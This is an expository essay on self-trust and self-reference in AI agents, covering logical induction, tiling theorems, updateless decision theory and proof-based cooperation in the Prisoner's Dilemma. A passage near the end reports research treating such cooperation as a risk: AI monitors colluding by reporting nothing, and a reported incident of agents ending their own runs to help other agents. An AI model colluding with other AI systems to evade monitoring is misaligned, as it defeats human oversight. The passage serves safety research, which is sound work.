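The principle says that if the probability of φ lies strictly between two bounds, the system is certain that it does. Now let W be the sentence "P(W) < 0.3". If P(W) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of that, and therefore of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0. P(W) must therefore be exactly 0.3. Because its inequalities are strict, the principle doesn't require the system to be certain of this exact value.

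Yudkowsky, in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), says the system would answer with certainty that the probability of W is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but would give a 30 per cent chance that it is slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is slightly above. The proof that a consistent assignment of this kind exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It pairs each candidate P with the set of all probability assignments that would describe P correctly. The theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, but gives no way to compute such a P.

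Yudkowsky said that this did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. That would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. A commenter on his post found a further difficulty. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. An agent can choose option A, which pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, or option B, which pays $5. Option A is worth $9 on average. But suppose the agent is sure it will choose B. The reflection principle then barely limits what it believes would happen if it chose A, so it can believe that G would probably be true in that case. Option A then looks worth less than $5, so the agent takes B and never finds out that it was wrong. An agent can therefore have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and still choose badly.

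Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, thought the result interesting but said that MIRI had "oversold" it, because nobody had shown that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had overstated the result's importance, though he still thought that a formal theory of self-trust was missing. Steinhardt seems right that MIRI oversold the result, which showed that a probability function can describe itself almost perfectly but did not establish whether any agent could use such a function.

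A function that no program can compute is a poor model of an agent. Demski has since pointed out that systems of this kind can in effect foresee the output of any computation, including their own. An agent can easily trust a successor whose every action it can foresee, but the Vingean principle requires trust without such foresight.

### Prices for mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives up perfect self-knowledge to get an algorithm that a computer can run. The algorithm revises its probabilities day by day as it computes. It treats each sentence φ as a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on day n is the algorithm's probability for φ on that day. A slow theorem prover outputs one theorem after another, which gradually reveals what the shares are worth.

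The traders in this market are programs. Each day a trader outputs what it will buy and sell at any given prices. It must run in *polynomial time*, the usual standard for an efficient program, and its orders must change continuously with the prices. A trader *exploits* the market if it can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. A *logical inductor* is a market that no such trader can exploit. To build one, the algorithm simulates more and more traders, keeps each within a budget, and looks for prices at which their combined trades make almost no money. Another fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's, guarantees that such prices exist.

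For example, suppose no efficient program can predict the digits of π. If shares in sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed around 15 cents, a trader could make a steady profit by selling them all, since only about a tenth will pay out. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits.

A logical inductor also comes to trust PA, within limits. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to PA having no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. But its probability for "PA is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of consistency in PA, but the inductor doesn't need one to become confident that there is no contradiction within any such length bound. The parent agent in the dam example couldn't reach that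 kind of confidence because it counted only proofs as reasons.

Sentences like W cause no trouble either. Suppose that for each day n there is a sentence that means "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, until no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will be on.

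### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

The first step towards self-trust is that a logical inductor doesn't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. Suppose a share of φ costs 40 cents today, while a contract that pays whatever φ will cost next month sells for 60 cents. A trader could sell the contract, buy the share, and keep the 20-cent difference. Next month, whatever the price turned out to be, it could sell the share and use the money to pay what it owes on the contract. If such opportunities kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market, so in the long run they disappear.

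The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *self-trust* goes further. Roughly, it states that

E_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least p,

where E_now is today's expectation. If an inductor now thinks φ unlikely, and asks how likely φ would be if it later came to give φ more than 95 per cent, the answer is at least 95 per cent. This resembles the soundness schema, with "I will be confident of φ" in place of "φ is provable".

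Taken literally, the condition would fail for some sentences. Let φ mean "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the later probability turns out to be 0.5 or more, φ is false, and the inductor should already treat it as false in that case. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with one that takes effect gradually as the later probability passes p. As in Armstrong's argument, this slight imprecision prevents self-trust from leading to paradox.

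Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, conclude that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This fairly describes the inductors' long-run beliefs, but the theorem covers only sequences of sentences that an efficient program can generate, and it guarantees nothing about any particular day. It also concerns the later prices of the same algorithm, whereas a self-modifying agent has to judge a different algorithm. A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, so one has to add a decision rule before asking whether the resulting agent tiles.

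### A restricted tiling result

Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, proved one result of this kind. His agent chooses action 0 or action 1 each day. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its actions, and actions in the far future matter less and less. Each day it takes whichever action has the higher expected utility according to a logical inductor. Eisenstat showed that, for any efficient program that produces a list of actions and any fixed number of days, the agent in the limit doesn't expect to gain by letting the program choose its actions for that many days. This holds even after rescaling the utilities to allow for how little later actions matter.

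The proof goes one day at a time. The agent takes the action that looks best today, so B's first action can't look better. The agent also expects its later expectations to agree, on average, with its present ones, and it knows that tomorrow it will again take the action that looks best. So B's second action can't look better either, and the same argument covers the remaining days. The proof's one assumption about the agent's beliefs is that "whatever I do next" has the same expected utility as the specific action the agent will in fact take, even if B chose the agent's last few actions.

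This approach is hard to extend much further. The agent has to be able to work out B's actions in advance, so B can't react to what it observes or to the agent's own prices, which excludes nearly every successor worth building. The number of days also has to stay fixed. If it grew, the agent would need more and more approximate equalities to hold at once, and nothing ensures that they become accurate fast enough. The agent could then be like a swimmer who is sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but who stays on the beach because he doesn't quite trust himself to continue at every stroke.

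Another difficulty is that an agent learns little about actions it never takes, as with option A above, and it may never have rewritten its own code. Finally, because utility depends only on the actions, the model leaves out situations in which somebody predicts what the agent will do.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* deals with some of these problems by having the agent look only one step ahead and allowing it to copy other programs. For example, an environment might reward a certain dance whose steps the agent isn't sure of but another program knows. If the agent can't see what that program would do next, it has a reason to turn itself into the program; otherwise, it can perform the next step without changing itself. The argument still depends on exact equalities that logical inductors satisfy only in the limit.

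It also fails if the agent sometimes tries actions at random. But without such experiments, the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may be nonsense. This tension recurs in later work.

### Deciding without updating

Demski says he lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed likely to be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thinks maximising expected value better describes how agents behave. He would rather prove safety properties of a system as a whole than have the system prove that each of its actions is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes a related result called Payor's lemma can replace it there.

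His decision rule comes from *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads.

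If the coin has landed heads, an agent that reasons from what it now knows will refuse to pay, since paying is a pure loss. But before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average, so the refusing agent would have wanted to change itself into one that pays. Its way of deciding therefore doesn't tile. An updateless agent pays, so it has no reason to make this change.

The theory has two versions, both of which use the agent's original beliefs to calculate expected utility. An agent using *UDT 1.1* compares whole *policies*, each of which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and adopts the best one. An agent using *UDT 1.0* considers one observation at a time. It chooses the best action in response to that observation, while remaining uncertain about how it responds to others.

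*Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, has an example that separates the two. You ask an agent to press a red button or a green button. Then you erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each.

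UDT 1.1 compares the policies and chooses green both times. For UDT 1.0, let q be the probability it assigns to the other press being red. Pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so red is better when q is more than two-thirds. If q is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green only $2. An agent that starts with this belief at both presses chooses red twice and gets $5, which is $5 less than it would have got by pressing green twice, even though its belief about the other press was correct.

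If the two occasions looked exactly alike, UDT 1.0 would press green, because a single decision would then determine both presses. Because they differ, the agent has a good reason to modify itself, since pressing green now and rewiring itself to press green next time would be worth $10.

### The tiling theorems

*Understanding Trust* models a self-modification as an action that forces the agent to respond in certain ways to certain observations. Each such action has a lookalike that leaves the agent unmodified. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore has a counterpart that behaves the same from the outside without modifying anything. For example, instead of altering its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to solder and then do what the new circuits would have made it do.

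The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes *policy fairness*, which means that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. An agent's expected utility may depend on whether it walks east, for example, but not on what kind of chip it runs on. Every self-modifying policy is therefore exactly as good as a policy that behaves the same way without self-modifying. UDT 1.1 could choose that policy instead, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

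Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in one huge calculation, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust.

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but the button example shows that it can prefer to modify itself even in a fair world. The second theorem therefore adds *policy coordination*, which requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must look at least as good to the agent as its own action for the same observation. The button example violates this condition because pressing green twice is the better policy, yet green looks worse at each press. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly preferred a self-modifying action. By fairness, the counterpart of its policy is just as good overall. By coordination, the counterpart's action, which modifies nothing, must then look at least as good as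 the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

In the third theorem, the agent does some reasoning about its own decision rule. Let m be a self-modifying action that the agent could take now, and suppose it forces the agent to do b on some later occasion. (The model has no explicit time, but "now" and "later" make it easier to follow.) The assumptions are:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action fixes a single response to a different observation, and that response isn't itself a self-modification.
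- **Fine-grained fairness.** Taking m is worth the same as taking its lookalike, given that the agent would do b later anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. The agent expects at least as much from "later I do my part of the best pair" as it would if it knew which action that was.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the later part of the best pair.
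- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will do.

The proof is then a chain in which each value is at least as high as the one before:

1. The expected utility of m.
2. The expected utility of m's lookalike now and b later, which is the same by fine-grained fairness.
3. The expected utility of the best pair of actions, where the present one modifies nothing.
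4. The expected utility of the best present action, given "later I do my part of the best pair", by faith in joint argmax.
5. The expected utility of the best present action, given "later I do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends", by action coordination.
6. The expected utility of the best present action, with no condition, because the agent already knows that it follows UDT 1.0.

So some action that modifies nothing is at least as good as m. An appendix proves a fourth theorem similarly. That theorem's coordination assumption is that learning one of the agent's choices never changes which action is best elsewhere, which is plainly false for the buttons.

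### How much the assumptions contain

Policy fairness nearly states the first theorem. UDT 1.1 contributes the ability to choose any policy. This matters because counterfactual mugging is also a fair problem, but an agent that updates on the coin toss still wants to change itself. The second theorem contributes less. Its coordination assumption requires the agent's choices to look good to the agent whenever they are good overall, which *Understanding Trust* itself calls "bold and unjustifiable".

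The assumptions of the third theorem remove the reasons for self-modification one by one, although no single assumption contains the conclusion and the agent trusts a later choice without knowing what it will be. Under fairness, self-modification can benefit the agent only by controlling a later choice. Coordination ensures that this choice is already the one the agent would want. The button example violates coordination, because red looks best on its own although green belongs to the best pair.

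Faith in joint argmax then ensures that the agent values that choice properly in advance. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Faith in joint argmax isn't obviously more natural than solutions that depend on unspecified numbers or the consistency of set theory, though those do look suspicious, as Demski says.

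Another limitation is that the model's agents have unlimited computing power and can modify themselves only by forcing particular responses to particular observations. In the third and fourth theorems, they can force only one response. Real programs are mostly rewritten to run faster, use less memory or find better answers, and an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for such changes. The theorems identify conditions under which an agent has no reason to commit itself to a response in advance, but they don't yet cover an agent that wants to improve its own reasoning.

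### Dropping unlimited computation

Replacing the ideal probabilities in these theorems with a logical inductor's creates a problem, because UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it has done little computation at that point, so an agent that kept to commitments based on them would be acting on nonsense.

*Understanding Trust* shows what should happen instead, using a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias and you see some practice tosses first. In one version, Omega asks only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses. An updateless agent then uses the evidence, and pays if it thinks the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega averages over everything you might have seen, and the agent ignores the evidence and pays. So UDT can learn from evidence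 when there is no good reason to ignore it. Demski and his co-authors would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but they don't yet know how to define an "observation" when the change is in how long the agent has thought.

The natural candidate is the agent's whole list of probabilities, but a sentence describing that list is too long for the inductor to have given it a sensible probability. Eisenstat has proposed an extension that assigns probabilities to such sentences, so that each day's update counts as learning the new probabilities. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that a version of this extension, with further conditions, will support a better tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

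UDT's reliance on original beliefs is also disputed more broadly. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad starting beliefs and fail to coordinate. Demski defends UDT in *Coherent Care* but accepts that the need to supply a prior is a "real cost".

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an informal, unsigned draft posted on a notes website in 2026, is a more direct attempt that starts from the third theorem. It first supposes that faith in joint argmax holds only up to an error ε. The conclusion is then wrong by at most ε, because no later step in the chain of inequalities magnifies the error. In the draft's second setting, the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards what each pair of actions is worth. The errors shrink to zero on average,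 and so does any advantage the agent sees in modifying itself.

The draft still needs a replacement for the old coordination assumption. One option is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another, and that one present action is best whatever the agent does in the other situation. The buttons violate the second assumption because the best press depends on the other press. A weaker condition also works, but the agent may then settle on a suboptimal policy. The remaining option is for the agent to try every pair of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It can avoid trying actual self-modifications by taking the lookalike now and choosing the later action in the ordinary way, but it has to try everything else, which is reckless when some mistakes are permanent.

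A guarantee that holds only on average is also weak for this purpose. An agent could strictly prefer to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, and the average would still go to zero. This matters because a bad self-modification may leave a different agent playing the next round, while a poor choice of button only loses the agent a few dollars. The draft also keeps the rule that a self-modification fixes just one response, and does not settle what happens when the successor has its own logical inductor.

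## The view that self-reference matters for dealing with other agents

An agent has to reason about its own reasoning when it judges a successor, and also when it and another agent can read each other's code. To predict what the other will do, each has to work out what the other will conclude about it, so even an agent that never modifies itself can run into self-reference.

The standard test case is the one-shot *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect, even though both would score higher if both cooperated.

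Now suppose each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's code before choosing. A player who switches programs can now change what the opponent does. Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out in 2004 that this makes cooperation possible. A program nicknamed CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching. But this cooperation is fragile, because two CliqueBots that differ only in the name of one variable will defect against each other.

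### Cooperating because of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the test for identical code with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if and only if there is a proof, say in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if the other provably does. Löb's theorem settles the question. Take two programs that follow FairBot's rule, perhaps written in different programming languages. Let A mean "the first cooperates with the second" and B mean "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

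1. A ↔ □B, from the first program's code.
2. B ↔ □A, from the second program's code.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that both programs cooperate, both searches succeed, and both programs do cooperate. If the programs are exact copies, A and B are the same sentence, and line 1 becomes A ↔ □A, the sentence Henkin asked about in 1952.

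Löb's theorem, which kept the parent agent from trusting its successor, can help two agents cooperate when each can read the other's code. The programmers write each agent to cooperate if it can prove that the other will. This makes it provable that if there is a proof that both agents cooperate, then both do. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the agents will find it and cooperate, given enough time to search.

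FairBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent will cooperate, and what PA proves is true if PA is sound. However, it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it an extra point.

### Proofs of limited length

Nobody could run FairBot as described, because when there is no proof to find, its unlimited search never ends and it never defects. A real program has to stop searching at some point, so DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", considers only proofs of at most k symbols.

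Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that two copies cooperate, but if the proof exceeds the limit of k symbols, both searches fail and both programs defect. One might expect this to happen every time, because each program seems to need a proof about the other's search, which itself had to find a proof about a search, and so on.

Andrew Critch (2016), a mathematician who works on AI safety, showed that it doesn't by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state the theorem roughly as follows. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and let φ(k) be a statement about the number k.

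*Bounded Löb's theorem.* Suppose T proves that, for every k above some number k₁, if □ₖφ(k), then φ(k). Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k above k₂, T proves φ(k) in at most k symbols.

Let φ(k) be the statement "two copies of DupocBot with limit k cooperate". If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies will find it and cooperate. This implication can be proved in T from the bots' code, so the theorem applies, and the copies cooperate whenever k is large enough.

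The proof fits within the limit because its length grows much more slowly than k. Writing k in binary takes only about log k symbols. The step that adds the most length is D3, where T has to prove that it has a certain proof. Critch assumed that the length of this step grows in proportion to the length of that proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough, because the argument applies D3 only to proofs that are very short compared with k. When they checked their work with the proof checker Lean, this step took up 96,000 of about 159,000 lines.

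Critch emphasises that cooperation of this kind depends little on how the opponent is written, unlike cooperation based on identical code. But the theorem doesn't make the search practical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k. Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs do instead of running them, because the searches would take too long. A practical program would need a way to narrow the search, or an opponent that supplied the proof.

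### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch drew attention to a shorter route to cooperation, which uses a lemma by James Payor.

*Payor's lemma.* If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the supposition.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

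Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs neither D3 nor a specially constructed sentence like L. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) takes x to mean "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, that is, if it will cooperate once it has verified that it will. The supposition then means that the group cooperates if it can verify that it is trustworthy. To make this true, each member can run a program that cooperates if it proves □x → x. By the lemma, everyone cooperates. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch estimates that this approach is about three times as efficient as earlier ones, measured by the length and complexity of the proofs.

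For provability in PA, the two suppositions are equivalent, because the formalised version of Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. Payor published five related constructions in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, and later added that they might be closer to simply using Löb's theorem than he had thought.

Demski is interested in the lemma because it may still hold when proof is replaced by probability. The analogue of Löb's theorem fails for an agent that relies on high confidence instead of proof, which removes the obstacle to self-trust but also the argument for cooperation. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), he replaces □s with "the probability of s is above c", for some fixed c between 0 and 1. D2 then fails, because an agent that assigns probabilities above 90 per cent to both "if a, then b" and a need only assign b a probability above 80 per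 cent, and each further use of the rule lowers this bound.

Payor's proof uses D2 only at line 2, where the conditional is a theorem. If the system can prove "if a, then b", it should give b at least as high a probability as a. D1 also holds if every theorem gets probability 1. The rest of the proof works unchanged.

Demski doesn't regard this as a finished result. The system has to know that its own probabilities obey these rules, and he has not shown that such knowledge is consistent once sentences can refer to their own probabilities. Later in 2023, Yudhister Kumar argued in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that a version of the result holds in a logic of the kind Christiano had proposed, but he has since described the framing as somewhat confused.

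A replacement would also help in practice, because cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very sensitive to which theory each agent uses, as Demski notes in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025). If an agent is almost certain that two theories are both sound, it shouldn't matter much which one it reasons in, yet the choice can decide whether the agents cooperate. But Demski has not found a general way of making decisions based on Payor's lemma. Critch's programs work only because somebody has already defined what counts as cooperating, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation would have to work that out for itself.

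### Simulating the opponent

Kosoy told Demski that the model in which agents try to prove theorems about each other seemed "poorly motivated". She would rather study agents that learn to reason about code by meeting many other agents. She also proposed a game that needs no proofs. Each program receives the other's code and must have an answer ready at every moment. After each step there is a small, fixed chance that the game stops, and each program's current answer then becomes its move. A program can play a form of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move in a repeated game. It starts with "cooperate" as its answer, simulates the opponent, and copies the simulation's answers once there are any. Two such programs cooperate throughout, and they avoid the endless regress of a simulation inside a simulation because neither has to finish simulating the other before it can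 answer.

For example, suppose the game has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping at each step, and the program needs 100 steps to discover that its opponent always defects. The game stops before then about 9.5 per cent of the time. The defector gets 3 points in those cases and nothing otherwise, so it averages about 0.29 points, compared with the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

Kosoy says that if the chance of stopping is small enough, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching to another program. This seems to require simulations that run as fast as the real opponent. If simulating a program takes twice as long as running it, an opponent could cooperate for the first 5,000 steps and then defect, and tit-for-tat would not detect this until step 10,000. By then the game would almost certainly be over. Kosoy also considers letting each program query the other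 directly, which might avoid the delay.

Simulation weakens the case for studying logic, since it can produce the same cooperation without any theorem about provability. It still involves self-reference, because each program simulates an opponent that is simulating it.

### Populations of programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied which programs would do well in a mixed population, using eight programs and the payoffs given above. Two always make the same move. Four simulate their opponent, mostly to see how it treats the first two. The last two, DupocBot and CupodBot, search for proofs. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

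They looked first for Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by switching alone, and allowed players to choose among programs at random. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which all the others can be built. Both players always cooperate in 16 of these and always defect in 4. In the remaining one, both cooperate 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses DupocBot at least one time in nine, and no other program is used in all of these equilibria.

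They then simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures, in which a program's share grows when it earns more than average. Every population ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in all of them. In 955 of them, it shared the population with the program that always cooperates and with TitForTatBot, which treats its opponent as the opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator. Adding two programs designed to single out the proof searchers lowered the rate of full cooperation to 97.5 per cent.

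In a second experiment, the programs had only partial information about their opponents. Each received a probability for every program the opponent might be, and cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with had a total probability of at least α. A higher α means more caution. *Transparency* is the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. One form of the information made programs with similar behaviour hard to tell apart, and the other did the same for programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

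| Caution (α) | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With α at 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. These thresholds depend on the answer to an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. If the answer is the opposite of what Duclaux and colleagues assumed, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

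The results also depend on the choice of programs. The study didn't include Kosoy's random-time simulator, so it doesn't show whether that program could replace DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this kind of cooperation as a danger. If one AI system has to report on another, the two may cooperate by reporting nothing. They expect language models to show a similar pattern, but they didn't test any. They mention reports of a 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents ended their own runs to get information for others. That looks like cooperation, but it doesn't require proofs about code, and it is far harder to prove how a large neural network will behave than how a ten-line program will.

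### Would a capable reasoner study this?

The best argument that self-reference would matter for dealing with other agents is that intuition is a poor guide to how these programs behave. CupodBot sounds friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Yet two CupodBots with a large enough proof-search limit defect against each other. Finding a proof that they defect would make them defect, so by bounded Löb's theorem such a proof exists, just as a proof of cooperation exists for two DupocBots.

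Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Making the same swap throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

Experts have made mistakes here too. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". They stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. The original claim seems obvious because the quoted statement looks false for an opponent that always cooperates. But any proof that the program defects also proves the statement,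 because it shows that "I cooperate" is false. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and bounded Löb's theorem again implies that one exists.

Anyone who designs agents that act on proofs about one another therefore has good reason to learn this theory, as does any agent that expects to meet such agents. Other agents have less reason to learn it. In the simulated populations, cooperation spread because it was advantageous, without any program understanding why, although people had written DupocBot beforehand.

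Agents may also have simpler options. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* discusses contracts as one way to make cooperation rational for agents based on language models. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects alone pays the other 2 points. A lone defector then gets 1 point instead of 3, and a lone cooperator gets 1 instead of losing 1. This makes cooperating better whatever the other player does. Neither player has to read any code, but somebody has to enforce the contract.

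### Why cooperation does not supply self-trust

Two FairBots can rely on each other, but this doesn't solve the problem of the parent and its successor, because FairBot can't even prove in PA that it is unexploitable. Let ψ mean "the opponent cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates exactly when □ψ holds, so the claim that it won't be exploited is □ψ → ψ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for opponents that it can already prove will cooperate. If the opponent always defects, PA can't prove that FairBot will defect in return, because that would amount to proving PA consistent. Our conclusion that FairBot is safe depends on our belief that PA is sound.

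This matters for PrudentBot, a program Barasz and colleagues also studied, which tries to improve on FairBot by defecting against opponents that cooperate with everyone. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. When the opponent is FairBot, PA can't supply the second proof, so PrudentBot has to look for it in a stronger theory, PA plus the statement that PA is consistent.

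Limiting the length of proofs changes the difficulty but doesn't remove it. For any n, T can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, by checking every proof up to that length. But nobody knows whether T can prove this in about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues found that 9 of the 78 pairings among a larger set of twelve programs depend on this question, because one program has to prove, within its own limit, that another program's search up to the same length fails.

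Cooperation works despite all this because the programs control whether the statement they prove comes true. In his comparison of Payor and Löb, Demski reads □x → x as meaning that a belief in x is reliable. A commenter objected that in these games it means being willing to make x true once one believes it, which is sensible if x is good and harmful fatalism if it isn't. Two CupodBots are an example of the harmful case.

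The parent agent in the dam example needs □φ → φ for statements such as "if my successor closes the gates, the dam will hold". It can't make this implication true by deciding to act on it. Its successor may be willing to cooperate and still close the gates because of a faulty proof.

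## The view that learning and testing are enough

People who build AI systems have mostly managed without a theory of self-trust. They train a system, test it, keep the changes that help and undo the ones that don't. A capable system might improve itself the same way, without ever needing to prove anything about its own reasoning. Two critics made versions of this argument to MIRI in 2013 with little evidence to cite, but far more is available now.

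### Two objections from 2013

One critic was Jacob Steinhardt, who had also thought MIRI's result on probabilities was oversold. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, he said MIRI's picture of advanced AI was mostly reasonable but separated self-modification too sharply from everything else. He argued that almost any form of learning changes the system that learns, so existing programs were already modifying themselves all the time. He thought anyone building an advanced AI, safe or not, would have to solve most of MIRI's problems, and he expected more basic work to produce the solutions as a side effect. Another participant, apparently Christiano, largely agreed but replied that finding important ideas early would still give people more time to explore their consequences.

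Steinhardt also expected that a practical version of probability would "behave locally rather than globally" and so avoid most of the trouble with self-reference. He admitted that this was a vague intuition, but an example makes it clearer. When a spam filter misclassifies a message, it adjusts the weights that caused the error. This adjustment involves no claim about whether all the filter's classifications are reliable, which is the kind of claim that Löb's theorem restricts.

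Whether learning is self-modification depends on what changes. One participant offered a pocket calculator as a test case, since it changes its memory whenever someone types a number but always follows the same rules. The spam filter similarly changes its weights by a fixed rule. Muehlhauser made the same point about people in his interview with Fallenstein. His move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism changed how he weighed evidence, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept the same learning algorithm. The line is hard to draw exactly, because a program with fixed rules can simulate one that rewrites its rules. Still, most of the learning Steinhardt had in mind doesn't change the learning rule, and the Löbian obstacle concerns agents that might replace it.

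The other critic, Jonah Sinick, had a background in mathematics and had worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell. He doubted that anyone could know in advance which kind of AI to study. One could model a self-improving AI as an agent that acts on proofs, as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions according to which scores win games. He guessed that there might be 10¹⁰ models about as likely as MIRI's. The first bridge designers faced trillions of combinations of materials and shapes, but each time they found a material too weak, they ruled out a great many combinations at once. Sinick expected AI to develop in the same way, through experiment, and thought that safety research would become much easier once the likely design was clear.

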